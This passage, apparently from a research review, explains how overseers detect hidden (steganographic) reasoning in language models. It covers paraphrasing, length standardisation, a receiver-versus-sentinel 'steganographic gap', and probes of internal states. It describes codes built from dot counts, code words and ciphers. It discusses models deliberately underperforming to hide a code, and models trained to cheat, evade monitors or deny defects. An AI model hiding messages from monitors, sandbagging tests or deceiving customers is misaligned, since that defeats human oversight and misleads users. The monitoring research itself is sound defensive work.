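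Paraphrasing can serve as a test as well as a defence. If a model depends on the exact wording of its reasoning, it should do worse when that reasoning is paraphrased. Lanham and colleagues tested this on mathematics and logic problems in 2023 and found no such dependence. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that models of that time were unlikely to be using encoded reasoning on those problems.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues describe a more elaborate version that Anthropic uses. Anthropic collects reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning, then trains one copy of the original base model on that reasoning and another on paraphrases of it. If the first copy does better, the original wording may have contained something useful that the paraphrases lost. But the paraphraser may have dropped ordinary steps of the argument, which would produce the same gap. If there is no gap, a code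 could still be present, because the first copy may have failed to learn it. This is plausible because Schulz and colleagues' models took a long time to learn steganographic reasoning.

### Standardising length and punctuation

Counts are easier to remove than word choices because a program can standardize them without interpreting the text. It can shorten every run to a single token, turn double spaces into single ones, and pad each text to the next multiple of 100 tokens. A statistic that has the same value in every text carries no information, so the monitor can block a code that relies on it without identifying the code.

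Shortening repetitions or padding texts usually leaves some variation. A row of 0 to 100 dots can carry up to 6.7 bits. If a program shortens every row to one dot, a reader can still see whether there was a row, which can carry up to 1 bit. Texts of 1 to 1,000 tokens have 1,000 possible lengths, or 10 bits. Padding them to multiples of 100 leaves ten lengths, or 3.3 bits, and adds about 50 tokens to the average text. Neither method affects a code in the first letters of sentences or in the choice between two synonyms, so the monitor needs a paraphraser for those.

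The rules also damage some ordinary text. A program that shortens all runs would turn 7,700 into 7,70 if each digit were a token. In Python, removing spaces from the start of a line can change what the code does. The program therefore needs exceptions for numbers, code, tables and verse, but counts can still carry information there. Roger and Greenblatt expect that code and scientific papers may need standardising as well as paraphrasing, and say it is unclear how well that would work.

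Standardising traces also removes information that a monitor might want. On mathematics problems, the length of the reasoning was one of the better signs that an answer was wrong, and making all traces the same length removes that sign. A monitor can easily avoid this loss by recording statistics such as length before changing the text.

Standardising text is more likely to do harm when the text goes back to the model that wrote it. Dots nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations, and a program that deleted them would have removed that benefit. When the text goes to a different model, as in a conversation between two agents, the first model has already finished its computation, so standardising the text does less harm.

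### Comparing readers who can and cannot decode a text

Standard methods for finding hidden messages compare a suspicious text with ordinary ones. But nobody knows what ordinary model reasoning looks like, because it varies so much between models. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues therefore propose comparing how useful a text is to different readers. A text with a hidden message should help a reader who knows the code more than an equally capable reader who doesn't.

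They call the first reader the receiver and the second the sentinel. In the case of hidden reasoning, the receiver is the model that wrote the text. Both do the same task, with and without the text, and the auditor must know the right answers. The usable information for each reader is

usable information = score with the text − score without it

and the steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's. Dividing the gap by the receiver's usable information gives a normalised gap, which is 0 when the text helps both equally and 1 when it helps only the receiver.

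In the locker example, either reader would be right 12.5 percent of the time without the note. Suppose that with the note, the agent is right 70 percent of the time, a gain of 57.5 points, and a comparable model is right 24 percent of the time, a gain of 11.5. The gap is 46 points and the normalised gap is 0.8, so the other model can't use four-fifths of the information that the agent can. Under this definition, whether a text is steganographic depends on the reader and the task. If someone tells the other model to count the dots and it also reaches 70 percent, the gap falls to zero, although the notes haven't changed.

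Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had created. In one experiment, models learned to track a coin through a series of flips while using code words for heads and tails. One model had two words for each side, "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 points. A sentinel that could decode only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, which gives a normalised gap of (0.52 − 0.37)/0.52, or 0.29. For a sentinel that could decode none of the words, the gap was 0.92.

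The gap depends on more than the number of unknown words. It was 0.29 when two words, "East" and "West", were unknown to the first sentinel. When the text came from the model that used only "Sun" and "Moon", two words were also unknown to the sentinel with no code words, but the gap was 0.70.

Another experiment varied the strength of the code. Qwen2.5 14B read its own reasoning in plain text, while a second copy read it with some words in a simple cipher. As the share of words in cipher rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. With a smaller model as the sentinel, the gap was negative when few words were in cipher, because that model was less capable to begin with and gained more from the text. A difference in ability can therefore hide a code or look like one. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues suggest using several sentinels and taking a gap seriously if it persists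 with the most capable ones.

The result of a test depends on the task as much as on the reader. The cipher changed letters but not digits, so a monitor could still get the answer to a math problem from the numbers in the text. It had much more trouble detecting remarks about being evaluated that the researchers had inserted. A test that checked only for the answer would have shown almost no gap.

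The measure can also indicate that a text has no hidden channel. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, without naming the nationality. The model then predicted the loan decision from its summary with about 88 percent accuracy. An untrained copy did just as well, because anyone can tell a favourable summary from an unfavourable one. There was no positive gap between the two models, so the researchers conclude that the code was open. Length that grows with difficulty would also produce no positive gap if ordinary readers could interpret it.

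Sentinels can also improve. In the coin experiment, making a sentinel reason for longer reduced the gap, and it decoded "Sun" and "Moon" more often. A small model was also trained to paraphrase the coded reasoning, and was rewarded for closing the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It almost eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the sentinel, whereas an ordinary paraphrase might have closed it by making the text useless to both the sentinel and the receiver.

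Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues see timing as the main weakness of this approach, because the test would miss a message that affects behaviour only much later. It would also miss a message about a subject that the auditor didn't think to test. A model could try to hide a code by doing badly on purpose when tested as the receiver, but they expect this to be difficult. A model that ignored its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious, so it would have to do only about as badly as the sentinel, whose ability it may not know. The codes in these experiments were all artificial, so we don't yet know whether the gap would reveal one that a model developed unprompted.

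### Testing for the ability to hide reasoning

A model can't reason in hidden text unless it has the ability to, so the ability itself is worth testing for. Shiromani and colleagues try to do this in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026). Transfer learning is the effect that training on one task has on a model's performance or speed of learning on another. For example, someone who plays the violin will usually learn the viola faster than a beginner, even if they have never mentioned the violin.

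An indirect test of this kind is attractive because direct tests can mislead. Models may refuse to hide their reasoning when asked, or may acquire the ability suddenly, late in training. But a positive result would show only that a model can hide its reasoning, so the editing test is still needed to check whether it does.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Developers can also try to make the readable part of the reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) does this with an extra stage of training that rewards mutual information between a model's chain of thought and its output. Its estimate of mutual information comes from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which used it as an additional reward during ordinary reinforcement learning.

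For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain z with output o is

r = (1/|o|) · [ ln π(o | x, z) − ln ( (1/n) · Σ π(o | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens, π is the probability the model gives to the output, and the sum runs over all n chains. Suppose there are four chains and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three, the average is 0.25 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or 1.16. If the output is equally likely after every chain, the reward is zero, because the chain gives no information about which output will follow. The training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the chains.

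A private code would earn this reward too, since it also makes the chain predict the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues therefore limit how much the model may change the outputs that follow from a given chain. If "I'll check the edge cases" used to lead to carefully written programs, the limit makes it harder for the model to give the phrase another meaning. This discourages new codes but would tend to preserve any the model already had, because its outputs are compared with those it would have produced before this training.

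They tried the method on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative:

| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for brevity | Monitorability score, out of 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Pressure to evade a monitor | Share of cheating solutions caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | Share of deceptive replies caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

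In the brevity experiment, the model scored 3.79 before the damage, so the method recovered 56 percent of a small loss. It also kept 80 percent of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss.

In the other two experiments, the model's behaviour changed along with its reasoning. The share of cheating solutions in the coding task fell from 86 to 27 percent, and denials of product defects in the customer-service task fell from 56 to 25 percent. The monitor was therefore judging a different set of cases before and after, and some of the improvement in its results may have come from the loss of harder cases.

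The limit on changed meanings also reduced false alarms. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5 percent of the remaining cheating but wrongly flagged 20 percent of honest solutions, compared with 4 percent with the limit.

These models were damaged on purpose, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. The experiments also did not include a model that hides information in token counts or repetition. An increase in mutual information would be hard to interpret in such a model, because the measure rises whether the information is in the words or in the number of dots.

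### Reading the text or reading the internal states

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from many organisations, recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other methods, because this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may become less reliable. One of those other methods is to read the model's internal states. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of harmful requests. Given part of a chain of thought, text monitors and a probe that reads internal states each predicted whether the model's reply would be safe. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on safe replies and the accuracy on unsafe replies, so guessing earns 50 percent. The scores were measured before the extra training.

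| Requests | Better of two text monitors | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The probe did better each time, by 4 to 8 points. Its access to internal states may explain only part of that lead, because probes learn from labelled examples of the model's own behaviour and the text monitors were fairly small language models. After the extra training, both kinds of monitor improved and the probe stayed ahead.

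This comparison concerns unsafe replies, but there is also some evidence about hidden messages. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) found that probes detected a secret with up to 33 percent higher accuracy in models trained to hide it than in untrained ones, even when the secret was hard to recover from the text. Internal states can also reveal a calculation that leaves no trace in the text, as they did with the numbers at filler positions.

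An internal reading is not always evidence of a channel, though. In the locker example, a probe would probably find the locker number while the agent writes its note, even if the note were only a weather report, because the agent has just read the number. The second session is more informative because the agent then has only the note to work from. If a probe can read "6" from the internal states just after the row of dots, but not before it, the agent has recovered the number from the dots. The experimenters could then replace those states with states recorded while the agent read a note with three dots, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the agent walks to locker 3.

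Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, but they can still edit the dots and watch which locker the agent opens.
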